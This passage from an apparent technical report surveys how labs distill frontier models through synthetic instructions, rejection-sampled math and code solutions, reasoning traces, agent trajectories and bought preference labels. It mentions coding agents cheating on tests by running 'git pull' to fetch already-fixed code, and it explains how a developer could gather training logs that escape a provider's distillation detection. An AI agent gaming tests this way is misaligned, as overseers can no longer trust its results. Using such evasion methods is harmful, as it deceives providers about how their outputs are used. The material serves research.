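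The same team adapted Self-Instruct to fill a gap in Slovene data. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each wrote about half of the 53,983 instructions. The team dropped the seed tasks. The models had favored some topics when allowed to choose freely, so the team gave them 600 subtopics, along with Slovene news, theses and encyclopedia articles to ask questions about. On a Slovene site where users vote between two models' answers, the finished model had a win rate of over 60%, and the team judged it comparable to GPT-4o. Style can sway such votes, as it misled the crowd workers in 2023.

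Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions. Training on these questions raised the MMLU score by 3 points over a run on web text alone. They also tried nine ways of rewriting an existing set of mathematics solutions. The best was a light edit in which GPT-4.1 improved clarity and formatting but kept all the reasoning.

The rewriter does not have to be a frontier model. For licensing reasons, the team used open-weight Qwen3 to recreate a mathematics dataset that other researchers had rewritten with Llama models. The Qwen3 version, which had somewhat more text, raised the score on a mathematics test by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original. A similar recreation of a programming dataset raised the score by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original.

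Cleaning requires even less of a model. *UltraX* (2026) instructs the model to delete advertisements, requests to subscribe and stray HTML, to rejoin broken lines, and to leave clumsy but understandable sentences alone. *DataOrchestra* (2026) uses a model to check heavier rewrites. The model compares each passage with its rewrite, scores whether the rewrite introduced errors, and writes instructions for the next pass.

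Frontier models are also useful for sorting data and for teaching skills that public datasets cover poorly. Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-5 pick out questions that require a web search and have a long, checkable answer. For *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the Allen Institute took existing prompts about calling software functions and had GPT-4.1 write the missing reasoning for most of the datasets. Labs still buy plain answers too. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long reasoning trace, Ettinger and colleagues replaced old responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

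### Exposure without a query

A lab can train on a frontier model's text without having an account. Gudibande and colleagues collected their whole broad dataset for free from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Any web crawl since then will have picked up some chatbot text, including articles and forum replies that nobody labeled as chatbot-written. DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base on plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, which could be true even if those pages included a good deal of ChatGPT's writing.

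Text written by proprietary chatbots spreads further through public datasets, because new datasets are built from older ones. Olmo 3's instruction data from 2025 includes 107,270 prompts from Evol CodeAlpaca, a programming dataset made by applying the Evol-Instruct method to a descendant of Alpaca. Open-weight models can also pass on what they gained from a frontier model. If the US agencies are right that Alibaba trained Qwen models on the outputs of American models, a lab that trains on Qwen's answers gets some of the benefit second-hand. This also makes leverage harder to estimate, since an open-weight substitute may owe part of its quality to the frontier model.

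Vreš and colleagues traced one such chain after their own student model often called itself "Qwen". They had unintentionally passed on the name by translating a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose answers came from a Qwen model. Of roughly 80,000 translated conversations, 694 mentioned the name, and the team regenerated those answers to name the new model instead. A model that calls itself a rival's product may therefore have picked up the name from a public dataset. The absence of such names doesn't rule out training on rivals' text, because a lab may have filtered them out. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, removed responses that mentioned other developers but kept the rest of the rivals' text.

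## Math and coding solutions filtered by automatic checking

In the Self-Instruct project, a researcher had to check GPT-3's answers by hand. For many math and programming problems, a program can check answers in seconds by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code on tests. A developer can then give a teacher model the same problem many times, discard the failed answers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. Sampling and filtering answers this way is called rejection sampling, and *DART-Math* (2024) calls the fine-tuning that follows rejection tuning.

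### From repeated draws to a training set

*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) uses a typical pipeline. The researchers sampled 16 solutions to each problem, with enough randomness to make them differ. They discarded any that lacked reasoning steps or a clearly marked final answer, then ran a checker that compares answers as mathematical expressions, so that 1/2 and 0.5 can match. A developer may then remove near-identical solutions before training the student on the rest with ordinary SFT.

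If each draw is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *k* draws give

$$P(\text{at least one correct}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The developer needs 1/*p* draws on average for each correct solution. At about 10 cents per solution, the price the hypothetical follower lab paid earlier, the figures are:

| Chance that one draw is correct | At least one correct in 4 draws | In 16 draws | In 64 draws | Average cost per correct solution |
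|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | $0.11 |
| 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | $0.20 |
| 10% | 34% | 81% | over 99% | $1.00 |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | $10.00 |

Similarly, in a bound from *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026), the number of draws per problem is inversely proportional to the model's probability of writing the correct solution, up to logarithmic factors.

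Sixteen draws on each of the lab's 10,000 problems would cost $16,000, and the lab would still have no correct solution for about 85% of the problems in the bottom row. A fixed number of draws also fills the dataset with solutions to easy problems, since a problem in the top row yields about 14 correct solutions and one in the 10% row yields fewer than two. The lab can limit how many solutions it keeps per problem and draw again only for unsolved problems. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), researchers raised the number of draws per problem from 4 to 64 over several rounds and ended with correct solutions to 1,363 of 1,373 problems.

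The last few problems cost more than the table implies because hard problems need longer attempts. In *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026), traces from the same teacher averaged 1,750 characters on easy arithmetic and 18,734 on graduate-level science. *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance* (2026), by an industrial team, describes a "yield trap" in which teachers often failed to produce a valid solution to hard synthetic programming problems, so costs grew faster than the number of usable solutions. One teacher used its tokens to recheck the problem's constraints and never wrote code that ran. The team had a judge model remove incoherent and unsolvable problems before paying for any solutions.

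### What the checker adds and what it misses

An automatic checker lets even an unreliable teacher model supply correct solutions, so cheaper competitors to a frontier model become useful as teachers too. Suppose a frontier model solves a problem half the time at 10 cents an attempt, and an open-weight model solves it a quarter of the time at 1 cent. Three quarters of the open-weight model's solutions are wrong, but once a checker discards them, each correct solution costs an average of 4 cents, compared with 20 cents from the frontier model. The frontier model is then worth its higher price mostly on problems that the open-weight model almost never solves.

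Checking only the final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was sound. A random guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so four guesses have a 68% chance of including at least one correct answer. Griot and colleagues sampled again after wrong answers, and about 97% of their questions were multiple-choice, so some of the 283,000 traces from one teacher that reached correct answers probably contain bad reasoning.

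Code has a similar problem when the tests are weak. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) ran known-wrong solutions against its tests and dropped any problem where more than 5% of them passed. Adding tests can cause the opposite error, where correct solutions fail. Generated tests lowered the pass rate of known-correct solutions on 134 of 257 problems, and by more than 50 percentage points on 20 of them. Some problems have several valid outputs, but the test accepts only one.

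Filtering can also remove the hardest problems. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used 445,618 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to competition programming problems, about a third of which passed the tests. A 14-billion-parameter student trained on all the solutions scored 54.1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. It scored 47.0 when trained on only the passing solutions and 52.3 when trained on an equal number of failing ones. The failing solutions came from harder problems, so the experiment does not show that errors help a student. Separating the effect of errors from that of difficulty would require correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. The experiment does show that strict filtering can lower a student's overall performance.

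A failed attempt at a hard problem may still contain many good steps. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which student models learned better from reasoning paraphrased by a model than from handwritten reasoning, even when the paraphrased reasoning contained errors. It also describes methods that keep failed attempts as negative examples and train the student to avoid them.

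### What students learn from reasoning traces

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it struggles to solve hard problems without writing down intermediate steps. Griot and colleagues measured how much these steps help by training students on full traces, shortened traces and answers alone. A 9-billion-parameter student averaged 86.2% with full traces, 81.5% to 83.0% with traces cut to between 9% and 14% of their original length on average, and 78.1% with answers alone. These scores came from training only a small set of added parameters. When they updated all the parameters instead, the answers-only score fell to 55.0%, and nearly every response ran on until it hit the length limit. The drop therefore seems to come more from the student not learning to stop than from an inability to reason.

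The shortened traces did fairly well because the models that wrote them were told to keep the essential steps. Cutting a trace off partway is worse. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model trained to operate websites succeeded on 41.5% of tasks when its training data included the teacher's full reasoning, 33.6% when it included none, and 26.8% when each block of reasoning was cut to 250 characters.

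Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, report what a student model learns from the answers and summaries that frontier providers return. They tested the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics. The teachers were DeepSeek-R1, which shows its full reasoning trace, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which hides it.

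| Training material | MATH500, R1 as teacher | JEEBench, R1 as teacher | MATH500, GPT-5.4 mini as teacher | JEEBench, GPT-5.4 mini as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 | 1.6 |
| Full traces and answers | 72.2 | 43.7 | hidden | hidden |

Training on answers or summaries made this student worse in every case. The fall to 1.6 is too steep to be a loss of knowledge and may come from garbled formatting or unfinished answers. MATH500 is also a less reliable test here because Zhang and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had already optimized the student for it. On JEEBench, though, training on R1's full traces raised the student's score by 15 points, while training on its answers lowered it by almost seven. The Frontier Model Forum calls reasoning traces a prime target for extraction.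 Hiding them makes imitation harder but does not rule it out.

When the web-agent researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a larger thinking budget, its visible reasoning traces did not get longer. They suspect that the model did the extra work internally and returned a more condensed version of its reasoning.

The wording and order of a trace also affect how well a student model learns from it. SFT makes its largest updates on tokens to which the student assigned low probability. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that many of these tokens were self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". They removed the self-talk and moved each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that led to it. People judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals, but a 32-billion-parameter student trained on them scored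 46.9 on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 54.2 when trained on the originals, a difference of about two problems in 30.

### The OpenThoughts experiments

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public study of how to build such data. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments, changing one step of the pipeline at a time. For each variant, they generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. R1 wrote the solutions except in experiments that tested different teachers.

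The choice of problems made a large difference. The best source of programming questions gave an average score 17.2 points above the worst. Mixing more sources did not help. The two best programming sources together scored 41.3, and the 16 best scored 36.4. An open-weight model wrote every solution, but the team then used small proprietary OpenAI models to pick the hardest programming questions and the mathematics and science questions that drew the longest responses. This added about 4 points in mathematics and 6 in code compared with random selection.

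For most questions, asking the teacher once, four times or 16 times made little difference when the total number of examples stayed the same. The team settled on 16 because it produced more examples from a limited supply of good questions.

Filtering the answers did not help. The team kept 31,600 of 63,200 mathematics solutions, chosen at random or by one of several filters. Training on a random half gave an average score of 41.6, compared with 40.0 for a half chosen by a GPT model's checks and 41.9 for all 63,200. The filters mostly relied on another model's judgment or on agreement between answers, which is weaker than comparison with a known answer. Still, the result agrees with Ahmad and colleagues' finding that removing wrong solutions before SFT can do more harm than good.

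The final dataset had 1.2 million examples, with 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. OpenThinker3-7B, the student trained on it, averaged 55.3 on 12 tests, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, which had learned from R1's traces. Over four generations of the project, the score on the AIME 2025 contest rose from 12.7 with 17,000 examples to 25.3 with 114,000, 38.7 with about a million and 53.3 with 1.2 million. The last step added few examples, so most of that gain presumably came from the better recipe. Other projects, such as s1 and LIMO, used about a thousand handpicked examples, but Ahmad and colleagues found that programming scores were still rising at 736,000 examples.

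### Why a stronger teacher can teach less

Guha and colleagues found that students learned more from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than from R1, even though QwQ-32B is weaker on several tests, by 23 points on JEEBench. With QwQ-32B as the mathematics teacher, the student averaged 44.2, against 41.6 with R1. For code, the averages were 44.2 and 42.3. With a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, students averaged only about 30.

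Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, confirmed this on a larger scale. They had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuned five students on each teacher's solutions, repeating the process three times. These are six of the teachers and two of the students, with average scores on four mathematics tests:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen2.5-7B student | Qwen3-14B student |
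|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 45.0 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 47.3 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 40.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 51.8 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 52.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 52.0 | 74.6 |

R1 was the strongest teacher model in the table but one of the worst at teaching the smaller student. With the larger student, it almost matched the best teacher, so a good teacher for one student may not suit another.

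Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a useful trace differs from what the student would have written while still making sense to it. They measure this by comparing each token's rank among the student's predictions with its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. For a trace with ranks $r_t$ and surprisals $s_t$, the measure is

$$\text{rank-surprisal ratio} = \frac{\sum_t r_t}{\sum_t s_t}$$

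and lower is better. A token that the student ranks second, with a probability of 10%, contributes 2 to the top and 2.3 to the bottom. One that it ranks 500th, with a probability of 0.01%, contributes 500 and 9.2, which pushes the ratio up sharply. A token that the student was already sure of contributes 1 and almost nothing, which also pushes it up. Across the five students, the ratio's average rank correlation with performance after training had a strength of 0.86. It needs only the student's probabilities, so a lab could buy a small sample from each of several closed models and use the ratio to choose between them.

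*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) also supports the idea that a trace can be too terse to learn from. Two teachers were almost equally accurate, at 58.98% and 58.92%, but the second had learned to keep its reasoning short. Training with the terse teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%. This method uses the teacher's token probabilities, which API customers rarely get. The pretraining experiments in *Ministral 3* (2026) also use them. In those experiments, the French developer Mistral got better results with its Small model as the teacher than with its much stronger Medium model.

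One exception to the pattern is *ScaleDiff* (2025), in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen teacher did slightly better than an 8-billion-parameter one on difficult mathematics problems, though the researchers chose the smaller one because it cost less. Guha et al. and Yang et al. tested only open-weight teachers, whose full traces anyone can read. A closed model might have better reasoning to teach, but a customer would have to start from its answers and reasoning summaries.

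### Frontier solutions as a starting point for RL

In an August 2026 post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert disputed a claim that rivals now distill frontier models during RL. He thinks the strongest models are too expensive for that and the gain would be small. He says frontier outputs matter mainly in SFT and midtraining, and most when a lab enters a domain where US models are far ahead, such as the research physics problems in the CritPt benchmark. In his account, the lab collects prompts, gets a frontier model's solutions and does a first round of SFT. It then generates and filters more data, much as in rejection sampling, and does extensive RL. He expects the frontier model's share of the final performance to keep shrinking as labs do more RL. He also thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on Moonshot's Kimi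 K3, despite the US accusation that Moonshot had copied Fable.

Lambert offers no experiment, but a first round of SFT could matter so much because RL needs at least one successful attempt at a problem. If a student solves a new kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts and gets eight attempts at each problem, it will solve only 0.8% of them at least once. If SFT raises its success rate to 10%, it will solve 57% at least once and can start learning from its own successes.

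Models can learn to reason through RL without a teacher's traces, but *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training with RL alone was slow and produced disorganized text in mixed languages. Adding SFT before RL fixed this, and SFT followed by RL became the dominant recipe. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Llama model learned substantially from scarce or noisy RL data only after SFT on explicit reasoning traces. SFT on final answers was not enough, and the best results also required 52 billion tokens of extra pretraining.

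*Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) compared RL from scratch with SFT followed by RL on school mathematics problems. The advantage from SFT was largest early in training and then diminished, as Lambert's account would predict.

How much RL adds depends on how good the SFT data was. Guha and colleagues report that two groups applied RL to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student and raised its average from 42.9 to 52.9 and 51.6. But OpenThinker3-7B reached 55.3 with SFT alone. Ahmad and colleagues' best 32-billion-parameter SFT-only student scored 61.8 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 61.3 for QwQ-32B, which was trained with RL, and 65.6 for R1. These results suggest that SFT on a teacher's solutions can be more than a preliminary step, at least for small models in well-covered domains. The students did benefit from RL indirectly, since their teachers were trained with it.

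The best model after SFT is not necessarily the best starting point for RL. In *PriFT* (2026), ordinary SFT produced a weaker model that improved a lot with RL. A variant that reweights tokens during SFT produced a stronger model that improved less, especially in the share of problems it could solve at least once in 16 attempts. The researchers think the variant had narrowed the range of solutions the model would try. SFT on complete reasoning traces may also be poor preparation for RL. In synthetic tasks described in the survey of reasoning models, RL generalized to new kinds of problems after SFT on separate basic skills, but poorly after SFT on complete traces.

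These experiments don't test Lambert's physics example, because Guha et al. and Ahmad et al. worked in domains where open-weight teachers already solved many of the problems. A direct test would use a domain where those teachers almost always fail. It would train one student on a frontier model's solutions and another on the few solutions an open-weight model can produce, then compare the two students after the same amount of RL.

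## Recordings of frontier models working as agents

A model can solve a contest problem in one response, but to fix a bug in a large program it has to find the relevant files, change them, run the tests and react to the results. An agent is a model that chooses such steps itself and carries them out with tools, and a trajectory is the full record of its work on one task. A rival can train its student on a frontier model's trajectories. Anthropic listed agentic coding and tool use among the targets of the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns.

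### From a run to a training example

A harness is the program that connects the model to its tools. In Terminus-2, which many 2026 projects use, the model writes an analysis, a plan and some shell commands at every turn. The harness runs the commands in a container, an isolated software environment, and sends back what the terminal printed. This continues until the model submits its work or hits a limit. The trajectory is everything the model read and wrote:

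$$\tau = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_n, a_n)$$

Here $o_1$ is the task, each later $o_k$ is the output of the previous commands, and $a_k$ is what the model wrote at turn *k*.

The lab then uses tests to decide whether to keep the run. Most projects use the rule from SWE-bench, the standard benchmark for this work. *SERA* (2026) describes how each task comes from a real issue in one of 12 Python repositories on GitHub. An agent solves the task if the tests that used to fail now pass and no test that used to pass breaks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks that people have checked.

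The last step is SFT, with a mask so that the student does not learn to write the computer's side of the exchange:

$$L = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the teacher wrote and 0 for the task and the tool output. The student still reads the masked text. Without the mask, much of the training would go into predicting file listings and error messages. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, masked even more. They trained the student to imitate only the actions and used a penalty to keep its reasoning close to what it was before. In their data, 83% of tokens were context (tool output and earlier turns), 11% were reasoning, and fewer than 6% were actions.

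Passing the tests is an imperfect filter. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) flags 53 tasks in SWE-Gym, a widely used training set, because the issue text contains the whole solution or the tests seem unrelated to the issue. Agents can also cheat, so *daVinci-Env* (2026) discards every run that used the command `git pull`, which can download a newer version of the code with the bug already fixed. Its team ran the teacher four times on each task and kept successful runs only from tasks where one or two of the four succeeded, which removes the easiest tasks.

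### What a long demonstration adds, and what it costs

Anyone can download finished bug fixes from GitHub, but Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* that these fixes don't include the steps the developer took to reach them. A trajectory gives a student model those steps, which it would not see if it copied only the final patch. In Sandha and colleagues' data, the first command explored the files in 99% of runs, and agents ran tests before 79% of submissions. About 39% of commands explored the code, 21% ran tests and 13% made edits.

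*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that long runs teach more because they show an agent revising its plan as evidence comes in and returning to earlier work when a later check fails. The evidence on length is mixed. Dropping trivial runs seems to help, but choosing the longer of two successful runs does not. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping only runs of at least five turns worked better than two other filters, even when the number of training tokens was equalized. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared the longest and shortest successful runs by one teacher on the same tasks. The longest runs contained more errors and recoveries, yet the student trained on them scored slightly lower, 12.7% against 13.9%.

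There is better evidence that learning to look before acting helps the student. Yang, Tao and colleagues masked the teacher's inspection steps, such as opening a file or listing a directory, which means they left the steps in the text but did not train the student to produce them. The student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Training on fewer turns could explain part of that drop, so they also masked equal numbers of turns of different kinds. The score was about 17% when they masked inspections of files that the teacher went on to use, and 19.7% when they masked unrelated inspections.

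Long runs are expensive because the model rereads the whole history at every turn. If each turn adds *k* tokens, the model reads about $kn^2/2$ tokens over *n* turns. At 1,000 tokens per turn, that is about 180,000 tokens for a 19-turn run and about 1.4 million for a 53-turn run, nearly eight times as many for less than three times the turns. Providers may discount the repeated text, but someone still has to pay for the failed runs. Pan and colleagues put the usual cost of a task with a frontier model at a dollar or more in 2024.

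### SWE-Gym and SWE-smith

Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym from 2,438 real issues in 11 Python projects that are not used in SWE-bench. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks and kept 491 successful runs, which averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens each. After supervised fine-tuning on these runs, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 7.0%. Scores were still rising when the researchers stopped at 491 runs, mainly because of their computing budget.

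Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made 50,000 tasks for *SWE-smith* by putting bugs into working code. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a limit of 75 steps and $2 per attempt. It succeeded in 36% of 17,906 attempts, so each success cost at most about $5.50. They kept at most three runs per task, because training on too many runs of easy tasks made the student model worse. Training on the remaining 5,016 runs raised the same Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2% in the same harness.

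The number of runs does not explain the whole difference in scores between *SWE-smith* and SWE-Gym. The *SWE-smith* team's student model scored 28.2% with only 500 runs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The tasks and harness both differed from SWE-Gym's, so either could account for the gain. The team also found that training on runs from more projects helped, while harder tasks did not reliably make better training data.

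Both projects show that training on a few hundred or a few thousand frontier trajectories can greatly improve a student. Neither trained a comparison student on an open-weight teacher's runs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a frontier model.

### The open datasets of 2026

By 2026, most teams that published agent data were using open-weight models as teachers. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) collected 71,000 runs from DeepSeek-V3.2, totaling about 3.5 billion tokens, or roughly 49,000 per run. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes CoderForge-Preview, which contains 258,000 runs from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, of which 155,000 passed the tests. *daVinci-Env* used Z.AI's GLM-4.7. *SWE-Next* (2026) instead selected 3,700 runs from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini.

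Several of the year's projects tested their student models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks in areas such as programming, security and system administration. The Terminal-Lego dataset comes from Yang, Tao and colleagues, and TerminalHorizon from Zou and colleagues. Sandha and colleagues work at Abacus.AI.

| Dataset | Teacher | Runs | Student | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
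| OpenThoughts-Agent | GLM-4.7 | 100,000 | Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 29.1% | 54.0% |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | GLM-4.7 | 100,000 | Qwen3-32B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| Terminal-Lego | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15,300 | Qwen3-32B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.4% | 24.3% |
| TerminalHorizon | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,852 | Qwen3.5-27B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.6% | 55.8% |
| Abacus.AI | A stronger model | 1,590 | Nemotron 3.5, 120B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60.7% | 69.1% |

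The gains in the last two rows came from a few thousand runs or fewer, with students that were already competent agents. TerminalHorizon's runs average 52.8 turns. When Zou and colleagues ran the same teacher on samples from nine other open collections, the averages were between 3.9 and 15.6 turns. Their student scored three points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 than one trained from the same base model on 32,000 runs from another collection. However, the benchmark has only 89 tasks, and the two collections differ in more than the length of their runs.

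Some labs train their own teacher models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an agentic teacher trained by RL on terminal, programming and search tasks, with each attempt allowed up to two hours.

### Strong agents as teachers

Public comparisons give little reason to pay for the strongest agent as a teacher. Raoof and colleagues trained a separate 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 runs from each of five teachers. GPT-5.3-Codex was the best agent of the five but produced the weakest student, which scored 21.7% on 100 SWE-bench tasks and 3.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The student trained on GLM-4.7's runs scored 28.0% and 8.6%.

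Yang, Tao and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly. They used 8,100 tasks that all four of their teachers had solved, in the same harness:

| Teacher | Teacher's own Terminal-Bench 2.0 score | Average turns per run | Qwen3-32B student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 20.6% |

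Claude tended to go straight to the fix. It had inspected the relevant file or directory before only 2.5% of its actions, compared with 13.4% for DeepSeek. When the researchers told Claude to look around thoroughly first, it solved more of the tasks, and the score of the student trained on its runs rose to 19.5%. A customer can therefore correct much of the weakness with a few lines of prompt. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 2,500 failed DeepSeek runs scored 16.1%, higher than one trained on 8,100 successful Claude runs. The failed runs did not work for an 8-billion-parameter student.

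The experiment may understate what Claude can teach. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the tasks, solutions and tests, which could be why it needed so little exploration. And the researchers kept only tasks that every teacher had solved, which excluded the ones where a frontier teacher would matter most.

### Where imitation breaks down

A student agent that opens the wrong file or misreads an error has to continue from a situation that the recordings may not cover. SFT on written solutions has the same weakness, but agents' tasks take more steps, so early mistakes can compound further.

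Loops are the clearest measured symptom. The SWE-smith student repeated the same basic command at least ten times in a row in more than 25% of its runs, compared with under 4% for its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Usually the student was paging through a file instead of searching it. Runs with ten repetitions failed 89% of the time. Pan and colleagues, who counted three identical actions as a loop, found that SFT reduced the share of the 32-billion-parameter model's runs with loops from 29.4% to 23.8%. Training on successful recordings of a teacher that rarely loops can make loops less common, but those recordings contain few examples of how to get out of one.

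Recordings do contain smaller errors. *daVinci-Env* masked the steps that led to error messages but left them in the text, so the student can learn from the teacher's recovery without learning to make the mistake.

One way to try to reduce the mismatch is to add the student's own successful runs to the training data. When Pan and colleagues tried this with 868 runs, the score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. They suggest that a stronger base model or RL might work better. In Raoof and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter student trained on GLM-4.7's runs improved from 23.7% to 35.7% on 100 SWE-bench tasks after RL on its own attempts. Without SFT first, the model's score fell from 5.3% to 1.0% after RL. RL helped in these experiments only when the student had first learned from demonstrations, and an open-weight teacher was good enough to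 supply them.

The student also learns the teacher's harness, including the tool names and the exact way to submit work. *ZGCM-1* (2026) therefore matches these in training to the harness the finished model will use. It also mixes in general instruction data, because training on agent runs alone made the model worse at interacting.

The choice of harness can affect a model's score more than training does. Before SFT, Pan and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 3.0% on SWE-bench Lite in the open-ended OpenHands harness and 19.0% in MoatlessTools, which leads the model through fixed stages. Training on the 491 frontier runs raised the OpenHands score to 15.3%, still below the untrained model's score in MoatlessTools. Some of the apparent gain in programming skill may therefore be familiarity with OpenHands. A lab that trains a student model on recordings of Claude in Claude Code and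 releases it in a different product could lose part of the gain from training.

The measurements show little sign that students learn their teacher's unnecessary steps, although SFT also gives those steps the same weight as decisive ones. On tasks that both solved, the SWE-smith student took 24.8 steps on average and Claude took 25.6. Steps missing from the teacher's runs did more harm. When *SWE-smith* included a test in the issue text, Claude solved more tasks but skipped writing a script to reproduce the bug. A student trained on those runs tried to reproduce the bug in 127 of 500 test tasks, compared with 379 for a student trained on ordinary issue descriptions.

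### Logs of ordinary work

A developer may not need to set up tasks if its engineers already use a rival's coding assistant. The assistant runs commands on the developer's machines, so the developer can save the requests, the commands and their output. The developer's own tests and code reviews then show which changes worked. If 100 engineers each finished five tasks a day with the assistant, they would produce 5,000 trajectories in ten working days, about as many as SWE-smith used for training. The developer would have bought the outputs for its normal work anyway. Vicuna's training data likewise came from ordinary use of ChatGPT.

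These logs have drawbacks as training data. Each task usually appears once, so the developer cannot choose the best of several attempts, and many tasks have no definitive test of whether the work succeeded. Engineers interrupt and correct the assistant, which makes it harder to tell what the model did alone. The logs also lack any reasoning that the provider hides. But the tasks are real, and the engineers' corrections show where the assistant went wrong.

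To the provider, this looks like ordinary software development. Anthropic says it recognizes distillation by huge volumes in a few narrow areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that closely matches what a lab would want for training. Engineers' requests are varied and spread over the working day. Their content does match what a lab would want, but so does that of every other customer with a large codebase. The customer can decide months later to train on the logs and do so on its own computers, which leaves no trace in the provider's traffic.

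Resellers could collect the same material from their customers' work, because a service that passes requests to Claude through its own servers can store both sides of the exchange, including the command output that a coding assistant sends back at each turn. Anthropic does not report whether any of the resellers behind the campaigns against Claude kept their other customers' sessions or sold them for training.

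## Preference labels bought from frontier models

A lab can train a student model to copy transcripts of a frontier model's work. It can also pay to have the frontier model compare answers that other models wrote, then save the results and train on them later.

### From scores to pairs

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that later projects adapted. The team collected 63,967 prompts and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Alpaca to GPT-4. GPT-4 scored all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To keep the scores consistent, the team put all four answers to a prompt in the same request, described what each score meant and asked GPT-4 for a reason with every score.

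The usual training methods need pairs of answers. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) averaged each answer's scores, took the best of the four as the preferred answer and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one. Picking at random, instead of always using the worst answer, was meant to make the comparisons more varied and more difficult. If the averages were 4.5, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0, the pair might be the answers with 4.5 and 3.0. The student's training data records which answer won but not the margin.

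### Bradley–Terry and DPO

The standard way to learn from such pairs assumes that every answer has a hidden reward, a single number for its quality, and that a larger gap in reward makes the label more predictable. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

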